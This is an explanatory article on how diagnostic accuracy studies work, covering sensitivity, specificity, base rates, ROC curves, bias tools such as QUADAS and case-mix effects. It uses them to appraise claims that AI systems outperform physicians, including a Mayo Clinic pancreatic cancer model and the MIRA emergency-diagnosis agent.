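# What diagnostic accuracy methods show about claims that AI outperforms human experts

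## What does a diagnostic accuracy study measure?

In April 2026 researchers at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reported that an AI model had found 73% of pancreatic cancers on CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal. The scans were taken a median of about 16 months before the patients were diagnosed. Specialists who reviewed the same scans without the model found little more than half as many cancers. This claim compares the accuracy of two tests, a computer program and a trained person looking at an image.

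In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers apply a test to a group of people, use a better method to find out which of them have the disease, and count how often the two methods agree. Doctors and statisticians have run such studies on blood tests, X-rays and questionnaires for decades, and they know a good deal about how the results mislead. Most published comparisons between AI systems and human experts come from medicine and have this design. Comparisons in other fields, where people and AI systems sit the same exam or attempt the same programming tasks, are set up in much the same way. People still have to pick the cases, decide what counts as right, and choose which figure to report most prominently.

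Three terms recur in diagnostic accuracy studies. The index test is the test under evaluation. In *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) define a medical test as any method for collecting additional information about a person's current or future health. This definition covers a radiologist's opinion as well as an algorithm's score, so when researchers compare an AI system with an expert, both are index tests. The target condition is the disease or state that the index test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for deciding whether the target condition was present. Many people call this the "gold standard", but Cohen and colleagues reserve that phrase for an error-free reference standard.

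The index tests in the Mayo study were REDMOD, a model that measures hundreds of features of tissue texture on a scan, and the judgement of two abdominal radiologists. The target condition was pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer, before a tumour is visible. For the patients with cancer, the reference standard was the diagnosis they later received.

### The two-by-two table

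If a test and the reference standard each give a yes or a no, every person in the study falls into one of four cells of a table. Cohen and colleagues reproduce such a table from a study of suspected appendicitis, in which the index test was whether going over speed bumps hurt.

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain over speed bumps | 33 (true positives) | 21 (false positives) | 54 |
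| No pain | 1 (false negative) | 9 (true negatives) | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 30 | 64 |

Sensitivity, from the first column, is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 33 of 34, or 97%. Specificity, from the second column, is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 9 of 30, or 30%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so the speed bump test wrongly flagged 70% of the people without appendicitis. According to Feinstein's *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced both terms, sensitivity and specificity, in 1947.

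A doctor seeing a patient knows the test result and wants to know whether the patient has the disease, so she has to read along the rows instead. Of the 54 people who felt pain, 33 had appendicitis, a positive predictive value of 61%. Of the 10 who felt none, 9 did not have it, a negative predictive value of 90%.

The 73% in the Mayo announcement is a sensitivity. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, used that term in AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*, where he credited the model with "nearly twice the sensitivity of expert radiologists". The announcement gives no specificity, but other reports of the study supply enough figures to rebuild the table. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports an independent test set of 63 patients who later developed cancer and 430 controls. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the model's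 specificity as 81.1% and the radiologists' sensitivity as 38.9%. REDMOD therefore flagged about 46 of the 63 cancers and missed about 17. It also flagged roughly 81 of the 430 people without cancer, so its positive predictive value in that test set was about 36%.

The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* quotes the study's conclusion that REDMOD "surpasses radiologists". REDMOD's sensitivity was much higher than the radiologists'. To judge the broader claim, readers also need to know how often the radiologists raised false alarms, because anyone can find more cancers by calling more scans suspicious.

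Some claims do not fit a table with four cells because the task is not a yes-or-no question. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Reuters, 2026) describes a tool that competed with physicians on puzzles that required naming one disease out of thousands.

### Why the base rate matters

The base rate, which medical writers usually call prevalence, is how common the condition is among the people who take the test. It has a large effect on predictive values, and most people underestimate that effect.

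Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and 10% of them have the disease. The test flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease. Of the 900 without it, the test clears 720 and wrongly flags 180. Only 90 of the 270 people flagged have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 33%. Two out of three positive results are false, despite the test's fairly high sensitivity and specificity.

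Now keep the test as it is and make the disease ten times rarer.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True positives | 90 | 9 |
| False negatives | 10 | 1 |
| Without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False positives | 180 | 198 |
| True negatives | 720 | 792 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 270, or 33% | 9 of 207, or about 4% |
| Negative predictive value | 720 of 730, or 98.6% | 792 of 793, or 99.9% |

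The true positives have collapsed from 90 to 9, while the false positives have barely moved, since nearly everybody was healthy to begin with. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The positive likelihood ratio makes this calculation quicker to do in one's head. It is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by it. At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, which is the same 33% as before. At a base rate of 1%, they rise from 1 to 99 to only 1 to 22.

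Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, but in practice they may not. According to *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), it is well established that neither is a fixed property of a test, because both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. The calculations still give a good first estimate of how a test would perform in another setting.

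About 13% of the patients in REDMOD's test set went on to develop pancreatic cancer. That is lower than in many studies, which use equal numbers of sick and healthy people, but far above the rate in the general population. If the base rate were 1% and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 1,000 scans would produce about 7 correct alarms and 187 false ones, for a positive predictive value just under 4%. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, recommends reporting performance at the base rate of the intended use and warns against using the inflated rate that comes from assembling cases and controls. It cites a meta-analysis of models that predict pancreatic cancer from health records. At the base rate of the general population, fewer than 1% of the people those models flagged had the disease.

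A test with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In this example, an alarm raises the chance of cancer almost fourfold, and a second scan may be justified for a disease that kills most of its patients. Mayo's researchers want the model to read scans that patients have already had for other reasons, rather than to screen everyone. They are most interested in patients at high risk, such as those with newly diagnosed diabetes, and have begun a prospective study that will count false positives. How many alarms are worth acting on will depend more on the base rate among these high-risk patients than on the 73%.

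### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Many tests, including most AI systems, produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. In bowel cancer screening, for example, a laboratory measures the amount of blood in a stool sample, and the screening programme chooses the level above which a person should have further examination. Cohen and colleagues quote a study that used a threshold of 50 nanograms per millilitre because its authors expected the Dutch programme to use it.

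When a test gives each person a score, those who score above a chosen threshold test positive. Sick people tend to score higher than healthy people, but the two groups' scores overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sick but also flags more of the healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Raising it does the reverse. The overlap remains wherever the threshold is set, and only a better test, one that separates the two groups' scores more, can remove it.

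The best threshold for a positive result depends on the test's purpose. A cheap first test used to send people home if they test negative needs very high sensitivity, as Cohen and colleagues explain, whereas a test used to confirm a disease needs very high specificity.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a test's sensitivity on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Suppose that four sick people score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five healthy people score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the test flags anyone with a score of 6 or higher, it flags three of the four sick people and one of the five healthy people, for a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all four sick people but raises the false positive rate to 60%. The curve for a useless test follows the diagonal, where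 the two rates are equal, while the curve for a perfect test goes straight up the left side and then across the top.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the whole plot as the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The nine people above make 20 such pairs, and the sick person has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Diagnostic Imaging reports an AUC of 82% for REDMOD, so the model would score a future cancer patient higher than a control about four times in five.

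The AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so researchers can use it to compare two scoring systems before anyone has chosen a threshold. But clinicians need a specific threshold to treat patients, and the AUC averages over many that no clinic would use. Comparing an AI system with a human is also awkward, because a radiologist who answers only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" supplies a single point on the plot, while the AI system supplies an entire curve.

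### Bias, applicability and reporting

If a study reports a sensitivity of 90%, a reader might doubt the number for several unrelated reasons. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026) complain in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* that people often don't distinguish between them.

Risk of bias is the chance that the study's design or analysis distorted the result. If researchers try twenty thresholds on their data and publish the one that performed best, the result is probably too high even for the patients they studied. Applicability is how well the study fits the reader's own question. A flawless study in a specialist hospital may be correct for the patients it included but of little use to a family doctor, because her patients come earlier in their illness and most of them have nothing serious.

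Completeness of reporting is about the write-up, and it doesn't show whether a study was well designed. For example, in their checklist, Cohen and colleagues ask researchers to state whether the people who read the scans knew the patients' symptoms, so that others can judge. They don't ask researchers to hide the symptoms, since doctors in ordinary practice usually know them. Mayo Clinic's announcement has a gap in reporting because it omits the specificity. Its readers therefore can't work out the rate of false alarms, but the omission is not evidence that the researchers did anything wrong. Whether the result is biased depends on matters such as how they chose the 430 controls. Whether it applies to people with new diabetes is a separate question, which even a fully satisfactory answer about the controls would not settle.

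Medicine took several decades to work out these distinctions. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, attributed the number of tests that looked promising at first but proved worthless to two kinds of flawed study: those with too narrow a range of patients, and those in which the test reading and the true diagnosis were not independent. The first STARD statement (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a minimum list of what authors should report, appeared in two dozen journals in 2003. The first QUADAS tool, which reviewers use to judge the quality of accuracy studies, dates from the same year. *QUADAS-2* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2011) had reviewers rate bias and applicability separately. A third version followed in February 2026, and reviewers can use it alongside an extension, QUADAS-C, for studies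 that compare one test with another.

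## What makes a comparison between an AI system and an expert fair?

Every diagnostic study has faults, and a reader has to decide which ones matter. The QUADAS tools are sets of questions for doing this. Most people who use them are writing systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a topic. Reviewers answer the questions for each study, then rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

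QUADAS-2, the 2011 version, sorted the questions into four domains: patient selection, index test, reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers had to say, for instance, whether a study enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients, whether its researchers fixed the threshold in advance, and whether every patient received the same reference standard.

### The ideal test accuracy trial

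*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) added a step before reviewers rate any study. Reviewers state their question exactly and describe the trial that would best answer it, called the ideal test accuracy trial. They do this once for the whole review, then judge each study by how far it falls short of that trial. Without this standard, reviewers can easily end up grading studies against one another, so that a weakness nearly all the studies share comes to look normal.

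The new version also has four domains. "Participants" covers who entered the study and how. "Index test" covers how the researchers ran the test and read its results. "Target condition" covers how the study defined disease and established who had it, including the reference standard. Reviewers rate these three for applicability as well as risk of bias. The fourth domain, "analysis", replaces flow and timing and covers how the researchers handled their data, such as leaving out patients with missing results.

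In their review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues (2026) applied QUADAS-3 to 28 estimates of how accurately AI systems detect tooth decay, and rated all 28 at high risk of bias. The analysis was at fault in 25 of them, mainly because the researchers had treated teeth or images from one patient as if they came from different people. Teeth in the same mouth resemble one another, so several teeth from one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

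Reviewers who use QUADAS-3 also rate individual estimates instead of whole studies, as they did before. This suits research on AI, because a single paper may report results for several versions of a model, several thresholds and several sets of test cases. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers showed ultrasound images of 103 kidney masses to ChatGPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They tried different prompts and picked the best one using the same 103 cases, so the AUC for that prompt, 0.69, is probably too high. The AUCs for the doctors who worked without AI, 0.72 for a junior reader and 0.83 for a senior one, don't have this bias, and a single grade for the study would hide the difference. The bias would have helped the model, which makes the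 finding that it did worse than the senior reader more convincing.

### Questions about the comparison itself

Researchers can measure two tests well and still compare them unfairly. Suppose an AI system and a doctor are equally good: each finds 90% of large tumours and 50% of small ones. One team tests the AI system on 80 large tumours and 20 small ones, and it finds 82 of the 100. Another team tests the doctor on 20 large tumours and 80 small ones, and she finds 58. Both figures are correct, but the gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in cases. If both had looked at the same 50 large and 50 small tumours, each would have found 70.

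*QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021) extends QUADAS-2 to studies that compare tests. It reports that only two of 238 comparative reviews published in 2017 had rated the comparison itself or planned to. The team settled on the tool's 14 questions with a panel of 24 experts. The main questions are easy to adapt to comparisons between AI systems and clinicians.

| What QUADAS-C covers | What to ask about an AI system and an expert |
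|---|---|
| Paired or randomized design | Did both judge the same cases, or did researchers assign the cases at random? |
| Blinding between tests | Could the expert see the AI system's answer, or did the system's input contain an expert's opinion? |
| Effect of one test on the other | Had the expert already read these cases once, without the AI system? |
| Advantage to one test | Did one side get more information, easier conditions or a chance to adjust to the test cases? |
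| Reference standard that incorporates a test | Did the expert or the AI system help to decide the right answers? |
| Same checks and similar missing data | Did researchers check both sides' answers in the same way, and did they leave out cases that only one side could not judge? |

The simplest way to test the AI and the expert on the same cases is a paired design, in which every patient has both tests. When a patient cannot sensibly have both, researchers can randomly assign each patient to one. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, provided that nobody can predict or influence which group the next patient will join. Randomized trials generally need more patients than paired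 ones because each patient provides information about only one of the tests.

Pairing is easy for an AI system that reads images, because the program can process any scan that a hospital has stored. But reviewers often compare average results from separate studies. EMJ's *AI in Urological Cancer Imaging Shows Strong Diagnostic Performance* reports on a review of 110 studies in which AI systems had higher pooled specificity and a higher AUC than clinicians. The comparisons were not always head-to-head, so some of the gap may have the same cause as the 24 points in the tumour example. Yang and colleagues did not design QUADAS-C to rate comparisons between separate studies, and they consider such comparisons intrinsically at risk of bias.

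The expert and the AI system must each be blinded to the other's conclusions. A radiologist who has seen the AI system's answer is no longer giving an independent opinion. If the AI system receives a patient's notes, they may contain the doctor's suspicions, and the system's score then reflects some of the doctor's skill. Doctors use notes in ordinary practice, so researchers may reasonably supply them to both sides, but they should first remove the conclusions of anyone whose accuracy they are measuring.

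Memory causes a similar problem when the same radiologists read scans with and without AI. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies of this kind. Most left a gap between the two readings, often of about a month, so that readers would forget the cases. Four reported no precaution. In another four, readers gave an answer, saw the AI system's output and could then change it. Some clinics would use the software this way, but the assisted answer always comes second, so part of any improvement may come from looking at the scan twice.

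The question about advantage (C2.4 in the tool) is the broadest. AI systems often have the advantage of being tested on cases from the same collection as their training cases. Nieri, Serni and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning*, describe a Thai study in which a model had 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity on photographs of the mouth, while oral surgeons had 90% and 89%. The researchers obtained the model's figures by cross-validation. They divided one collection of images into parts, trained the model on all but one part, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this for each part. The test images therefore came from the same hospitals and cameras as the training images. Nieri and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias and left it out of their pooled comparison with human experts.

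External validation, which tests a model on cases from outside the collection used to build it, removes much of this advantage and usually lowers the model's score. Kachmar and colleagues cite a review of radiology algorithms in which 70 of 86 did worse on external data.

A paired design can still favour one side if researchers filter the cases. The review *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 28 studies had excluded poor-quality images. Such images can reduce one side's accuracy more than the other's. In a study of prostate MRI that Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed, a model's AUC was 0.71 on better scans and 0.63 on worse ones, while the radiologists' performance did not decline.

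The question about the reference standard (C3.2) can reveal an advantage for the humans. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found a study of chest X-rays in which the researchers derived the correct answers from the readings of radiologists taking part in the test. Those radiologists were scored partly on whether they agreed with themselves. If an AI system had spotted something they all missed, it would have been counted as an error.

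Reviewers can rate a comparison at low risk of bias only if they have first rated the accuracy of each test at low risk. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that biases in two tests may cancel out, but they consider this hard to predict. They also say that the questions rest mainly on theory and expert consensus, with little direct evidence of how much each fault shifts results. A high-risk rating is therefore a reason to doubt the comparison, but it does not estimate the size of the error.

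### An ideal trial for one task

For the Mayo Clinic study of REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, a reviewer might ask, for example, whether REDMOD is more accurate than abdominal radiologists at identifying who will develop pancreatic cancer among people with newly diagnosed diabetes who have an abdominal CT scan for any reason.

The ideal trial would enroll all such patients at several hospitals over a fixed period, including those with blurred scans or an inflamed pancreas. REDMOD's developers would fix the model and its threshold before the first patient entered. Radiologists would read all the same scans as the model, with the same clinical information and instructions to look for early signs of pancreatic cancer. Neither would have access to the other's answers.

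The target condition might be pancreatic cancer diagnosed within three years of the scan. Researchers would follow every patient for those three years, regardless of the model's or the radiologists' results, and the doctors making the final diagnosis would know neither result. This is difficult because an alarm normally leads to more tests, and more tests find more cancers. If only the model's alarms led to a second scan, the study would confirm the model's correct alarms sooner and more often than the radiologists'. The study would need to offer the same second scan after an alarm from either the model or the radiologists.

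In the analysis, the researchers would account for every patient, including any whose scan the software could not process. They would report sensitivity and specificity for both the software and the experts, and compare them using statistics suited to paired results.

The actual study met some of these conditions. The radiologists and the model examined the same scans, and for patients with cancer, the later diagnosis did not depend on either. But the researchers assembled separate groups of people with and without later cancer instead of enrolling patients as they arrived. They also chose scans that doctors had originally read as normal, which excluded cancers the doctors had already spotted. This sample is reasonable for testing whether a model can detect what doctors miss, but poor for testing whether it is better than doctors overall, because the doctors get no credit for the cancers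 they caught.

The ideal trial would be slow and expensive. If 1% of the patients developed cancer, researchers would have to enrol about 6,300 people and wait three years to see 63 cancers, the number in the Mayo test set. Researchers who use stored scans can have an answer within months. This is often a reasonable compromise for an early study, but it becomes a problem when they announce the result as if they had run the larger trial.

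### How often published comparisons are fair

Early comparisons were mostly poor. In 2019 Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 studies that compared health professionals with deep learning, the technique behind most modern image-reading systems. According to a summary by Kachmar and colleagues, 25 of the 82 studies reported external validation, and only 14 of those tested the model and the clinicians on the same external sample, which is the test a reader would most want to see. A year later Nagendran and colleagues found two published randomized trials and 81 non-randomized comparisons. Most of the non-randomized comparisons were at high risk of bias, and some abstracts contained stronger claims than the evidence supported.

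Reviewers did not always look for these faults. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined 48 reviews of AI accuracy and found that 12 had not assessed study quality. Another 27 used QUADAS-2 to rate a total of 423 studies. Patient selection was the weakest domain, with 57.5% of the studies at high or unclear risk of bias. Many of these ratings were "unclear". Among 115 studies of CT, MRI and similar scans, reviewers rated patient selection as unclear in 47% and high-risk in 14%, so the most common problem was missing information about how patients were chosen.

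Many studies still do not compare AI directly with clinicians. In the review by Lu and colleagues, 8 of the 28 studies tested AI systems and clinicians on the same data. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, 5 compared AI directly with specialist physicians and 8 used no comparator except the reference standard.

Studies that compare AI and experts directly often have other faults. Nieri and colleagues looked for oral cancer studies with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, and excluded 84 of the 146 papers they read in full because the photographs lacked this confirmation. Using QUADAS-C, they rated none of the eight remaining studies at low risk of bias, most often because of how researchers had selected patients or tested the model. Many test sets included photographs of healthy mouths, which are presumably easier to tell from cancer than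 other lesions are.

Only three of the eight studies contributed to the pooled comparison between deep learning and human experts, and they disagreed. In one, the model and seven oral cancer specialists performed almost equally well. In another, two specialists beat the model on both sensitivity and specificity. In the third, the model found 97% of the cancers and a group of senior dentists found 78%, but the model wrongly flagged 9% of the other cases, compared with 3% for the dentists. Nieri and colleagues concluded that deep learning was comparable to human experts. Their pooled estimate for sensitivity favoured the models by 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 points worse to 21 points better. That range is compatible with equal performance, but also with a clear advantage for either side.

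*AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, a review by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), provides stronger evidence for AI. It covers the detection of a blockage in a main artery of the brain on a plain CT scan, which is difficult for people. The review included only studies that compared AI and experts head-to-head, using test patients independent of the model's development. Across ten studies and 3,632 patients, AI systems that used only the images had a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 62% for expert readers. Their specificity was 88%, compared with 86% for the experts, so they did not find more blockages simply by calling more scans suspicious. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had a blockage, AI would detect 156 of them and experts 124, with slightly fewer false alarms from AI.

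Zhou and colleagues still called this evidence low-certainty. All ten studies used old scans, and about half the patients in the typical test set had a blockage, whereas the reviewers used 20% as their main example of the rate in emergency practice. They rated all ten studies at high risk of bias using QUADAS-3, but nine of the ten at low risk using PROBAST+AI, a tool for studies of prediction models.

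Such a disagreement suggests that overall ratings are too coarse. If every study on a topic receives the same grade, as in the stroke and tooth decay reviews, readers cannot use it to pick out the better ones. The reasons for the grade are more useful. An unusually high share of sick patients affects both the AI system and the experts, and may leave the difference between them roughly unchanged, whereas a prompt or threshold chosen on the test cases helps only the AI system. The name of the assessment tool also guarantees little. *Detection of oral potentially malignant disorders and oral cancer* (Soto Ayén, Rodríguez Molinero and colleagues, 2026) applied QUADAS-C to 21 studies, although the review had defined no comparison group.

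Studies of doctors working with AI also vary in quality. Zhao and colleagues found concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies they reviewed. In the 23 they could pool, AI assistance raised clinicians' sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, and a change in the clinicians' threshold for calling a case positive would not by itself improve both.

Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues examined both kinds of comparison in November 2026. Of their 21 radiology studies, 18 were retrospective or cross-sectional, and only three had a low risk of bias in every domain. None of those three showed AI alone outperforming radiologists. One was the MASAI trial, which tested AI as an aid to screening, and another measured reading time. The third was a prospective French study of broken bones, in which two AI products working alone were right about 92% of the time, emergency physicians were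 right 93% of the time, and radiologists using AI were right 97.6% of the time.

Some of the results most favourable to AI alone came from weaker studies. In one lung cancer study, an algorithm had a sensitivity of 90% and radiologists 60%, but the validation set contained only ten cancers, so the difference was three patients. The algorithm also had ten times the radiologists' false positive rate. In a small French study that used CT to check X-ray readings, a radiologist had higher sensitivity and specificity than the software. Many of these studies tested products that are now several years old, so they are better evidence of how researchers have run comparisons than of what the newest systems can do.

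Breast screening shows that better comparisons are feasible. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, assessed 13 studies with an AI-specific version of QUADAS and rated most domains at low risk of bias. Ten of the studies drew on consecutive women from the screened population, which is easier when a programme already invites everyone in an age group. The main weakness was the follow-up of women whom screening had cleared. Seven studies checked a cancer registry for later diagnoses. The other six counted only cancers found at screening, so they would have counted a cancer that both the AI system and the radiologists missed as a correct all-clear for both.

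## How does the choice of cases change who wins?

The breast screening studies could include nearly every woman who came for a mammogram. Most researchers who compare AI with experts have to assemble a test set, so they decide how many of the cases will be severe, mild, healthy or confusing. These proportions are called the case mix or, in medical writing, the spectrum. A paired design makes the comparison fair for the cases in the set, but the same AI system can outperform the same expert on one mix and do worse on another.

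Suppose an AI system detects 95% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones, while an expert detects 85% and 75%. Each one's overall sensitivity is the average of its two figures, weighted by the share of cancers that are advanced and the share that are early.

| Share of cancers that are advanced | AI system | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 83% |
| 60% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% | 70.5% | 78% |

A hospital that mostly sees late disease would correctly find that the AI system beats human experts by 5 points, while a screening programme that mostly sees early disease would, also correctly, find that it loses to them by 7.5 points.

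The mix of people without the disease matters just as much. Suppose the AI system correctly rules out cancer in 98% of healthy people but only 70% of people with an inflamed pancreas, which can look like cancer, while the expert does so in 95% and 85%. If 90% of the people without cancer are healthy and the rest have an inflamed pancreas, the AI system has the higher specificity, 95.2% to the expert's 94%. If half of them have an inflamed pancreas, the expert has the higher specificity, 90% to 84%. Researchers who leave out the inflamed cases because they are borderline will report a specificity of 98% for the AI system and 95% for the expert.

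A different mix of cases can reverse the ranking only if the AI does better on some kinds of cases and the experts do better on others. If one side does better in every group, a new mix changes only the size of its lead. Researchers can therefore deal with much of the problem by reporting results for early and advanced cases separately. Readers can then reweight the results to match their own patients, unless those patients include a group that was missing from the test set.

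### Very sick patients and very healthy controls

The most lopsided mix of cases comes from a case-control study, in which researchers collect people known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to bias, describes the first group as "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the second as the "healthiest of the healthy", which raises specificity. Such a study leaves out the people doctors order the test for in practice, those with suspicious symptoms who might or might not have the disease.

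The case-control design is common. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe*, a review of blood tests for a tick-borne infection, covered 57 case-control studies and only 18 that recruited patients without first sorting them into sick and well. The reviewers rated all 57 at high risk of bias because of how the studies selected patients.

In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues estimated how much this inflates results, using 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Case-control studies gave odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a plausible range of 2 to 4.5 times.

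A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16, because the odds of a positive result are 4 to 1 in the sick and 1 to 4 in the healthy. Tripling the odds ratio to 48 raises sensitivity and specificity by only about seven percentage points, to about 87% each. Seven points is still as large as many of the reported gaps between AI systems and experts, so an AI system's score from a case-control study is not comparable with a doctor's score from ordinary practice. If the AI system and the doctors judged the same case-control set, both scores are probably too high, and the gap between them could be too wide or too narrow.

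Researchers sometimes have little choice but to use a case-control design, because when a condition is rare, enrolling patients as they arrive would provide too few cases. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in a conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, explain that they used this design to study hearing tests for children starting school because so few of the children had hearing loss.

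For rare conditions, a nested case-control study is a better version of the design. Researchers start with a defined group of patients suspected of having the disease, and take both the cases and the controls from it. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* tested this approach on patients with a suspected blood clot in a deep vein. Across 100 simulated samples, the average results closely matched those from the whole group. This would suit comparisons with experts, whose time is expensive. A radiologist could read the scans of every patient who had cancer in a hospital's archive of suspected cases, and a random tenth of the rest. Researchers could then weight the results to represent the full group.

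### MIRA and the eight diagnoses

A study of emergency patients shows how hard it can be to judge the effect of case selection. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent that works inside a simulated hospital records system. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024. It questions a second AI program, which plays the patient and answers from a real patient's notes. MIRA then orders tests, reads the results, names a diagnosis and prescribes treatment.

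The notes came from 574 patients admitted to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Every patient had one of eight conditions: appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflammation of the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, a blood clot in the lung, or pancreatic cancer. MIRA identified the correct condition in 88.9% of cases. It missed only 2 of the 148 cases of appendicitis, but its accuracy was 72.4% for pneumonia and 77.6% for urinary tract infections.

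Two groups of physicians from Germany worked on 311 of these cases, using the same simulated patients and tests. One group had four board-certified physicians, who had finished their specialist training. The other had four residents and two board-certified physicians, which is closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department. Within each group, one physician worked on each case.

| | Cases | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
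|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight conditions | 311 | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Pancreatitis only | 42 | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |

MIRA was right in about 273 cases and the board-certified physicians in about 243, a difference too large to attribute to chance. MIRA's lead was widest for pancreatitis and marginal for lung clots and gallbladder disease. It was level with the physicians on pancreatic cancer, where patients often arrived with earlier scans or biopsies that both could look up.

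MIRA did at least about as well as the board-certified physicians on each of the eight conditions, so those physicians would not come out clearly ahead however the conditions were weighted. The reversal in the cancer example could not happen here, at least among patients like those in the study.

In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), which contains the referees' reports and the team's answers, referees questioned which patients were missing from the study. One objected that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, without the vague or overlapping illnesses common in emergency medicine. Another said that the team had removed ambiguous patients, and that everyone in the set had needed admission to hospital.

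The team replied that the task was open-ended. Neither MIRA nor the physicians saw the list of eight, so neither could succeed by picking from it. Many patients had vague complaints, other diseases and long lists of medicines. Two physicians had reviewed 600 cases and excluded 26, all because essential information, such as a chest X-ray taken elsewhere, was missing from the records.

These are good answers, but an earlier filter matters more than the 26 exclusions. Ferber and colleagues kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis on leaving hospital. They wanted cases that someone could solve with the first day's information, which is reasonable. But the filter also removed patients whose illness first looked like something else, who would benefit most from a better diagnostician. Because of the filter, Boston's emergency doctors had got essentially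 every remaining case right, so the set can't show whether MIRA is better than they were.

The team also used MIRA's results when it drew the 311 cases. For conditions with few patients, it preserved the proportion of cases that MIRA had got right. This stops an unlucky draw from misrepresenting MIRA's accuracy and shouldn't favour MIRA on average, but ideally the choice of cases would not depend on either side's answers.

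A closed list of diseases does show that MIRA can recognize those diseases without a hint, but not how often it would wrongly diagnose them in people who have something else. MIRA found nearly every case of appendicitis, but the set contained nobody with a stomach bug or a ruptured ovarian cyst, so a tendency to suspect appendicitis too readily would have had little effect on its score. The closed list may also have helped the physicians. Each board-certified physician worked through about 78 cases and could have noticed that the same few diseases kept appearing, whereas MIRA began a new conversation for every patient.

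The severity of the cases may also have favoured MIRA. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the original records, while the board-certified physicians requested 28%. When every patient is ill enough to be admitted, extra tests usually detect a problem. Physicians used to departments where many patients go home may have good reason to order fewer. The study did not test this explanation.

In response to the referees, the team tested MIRA on patients who could safely go home. It wrote 80 cases of pneumonia or lung clots based on real records, in which 38 patients needed admission and 42 did not. MIRA admitted all 38, but also 9 of the 42, mostly people with lung clots. No physicians took this test, so it can't show whether MIRA or physicians make better decisions. It does show that MIRA admits some patients unnecessarily, an error that a set made up entirely of admitted patients could not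 reveal.

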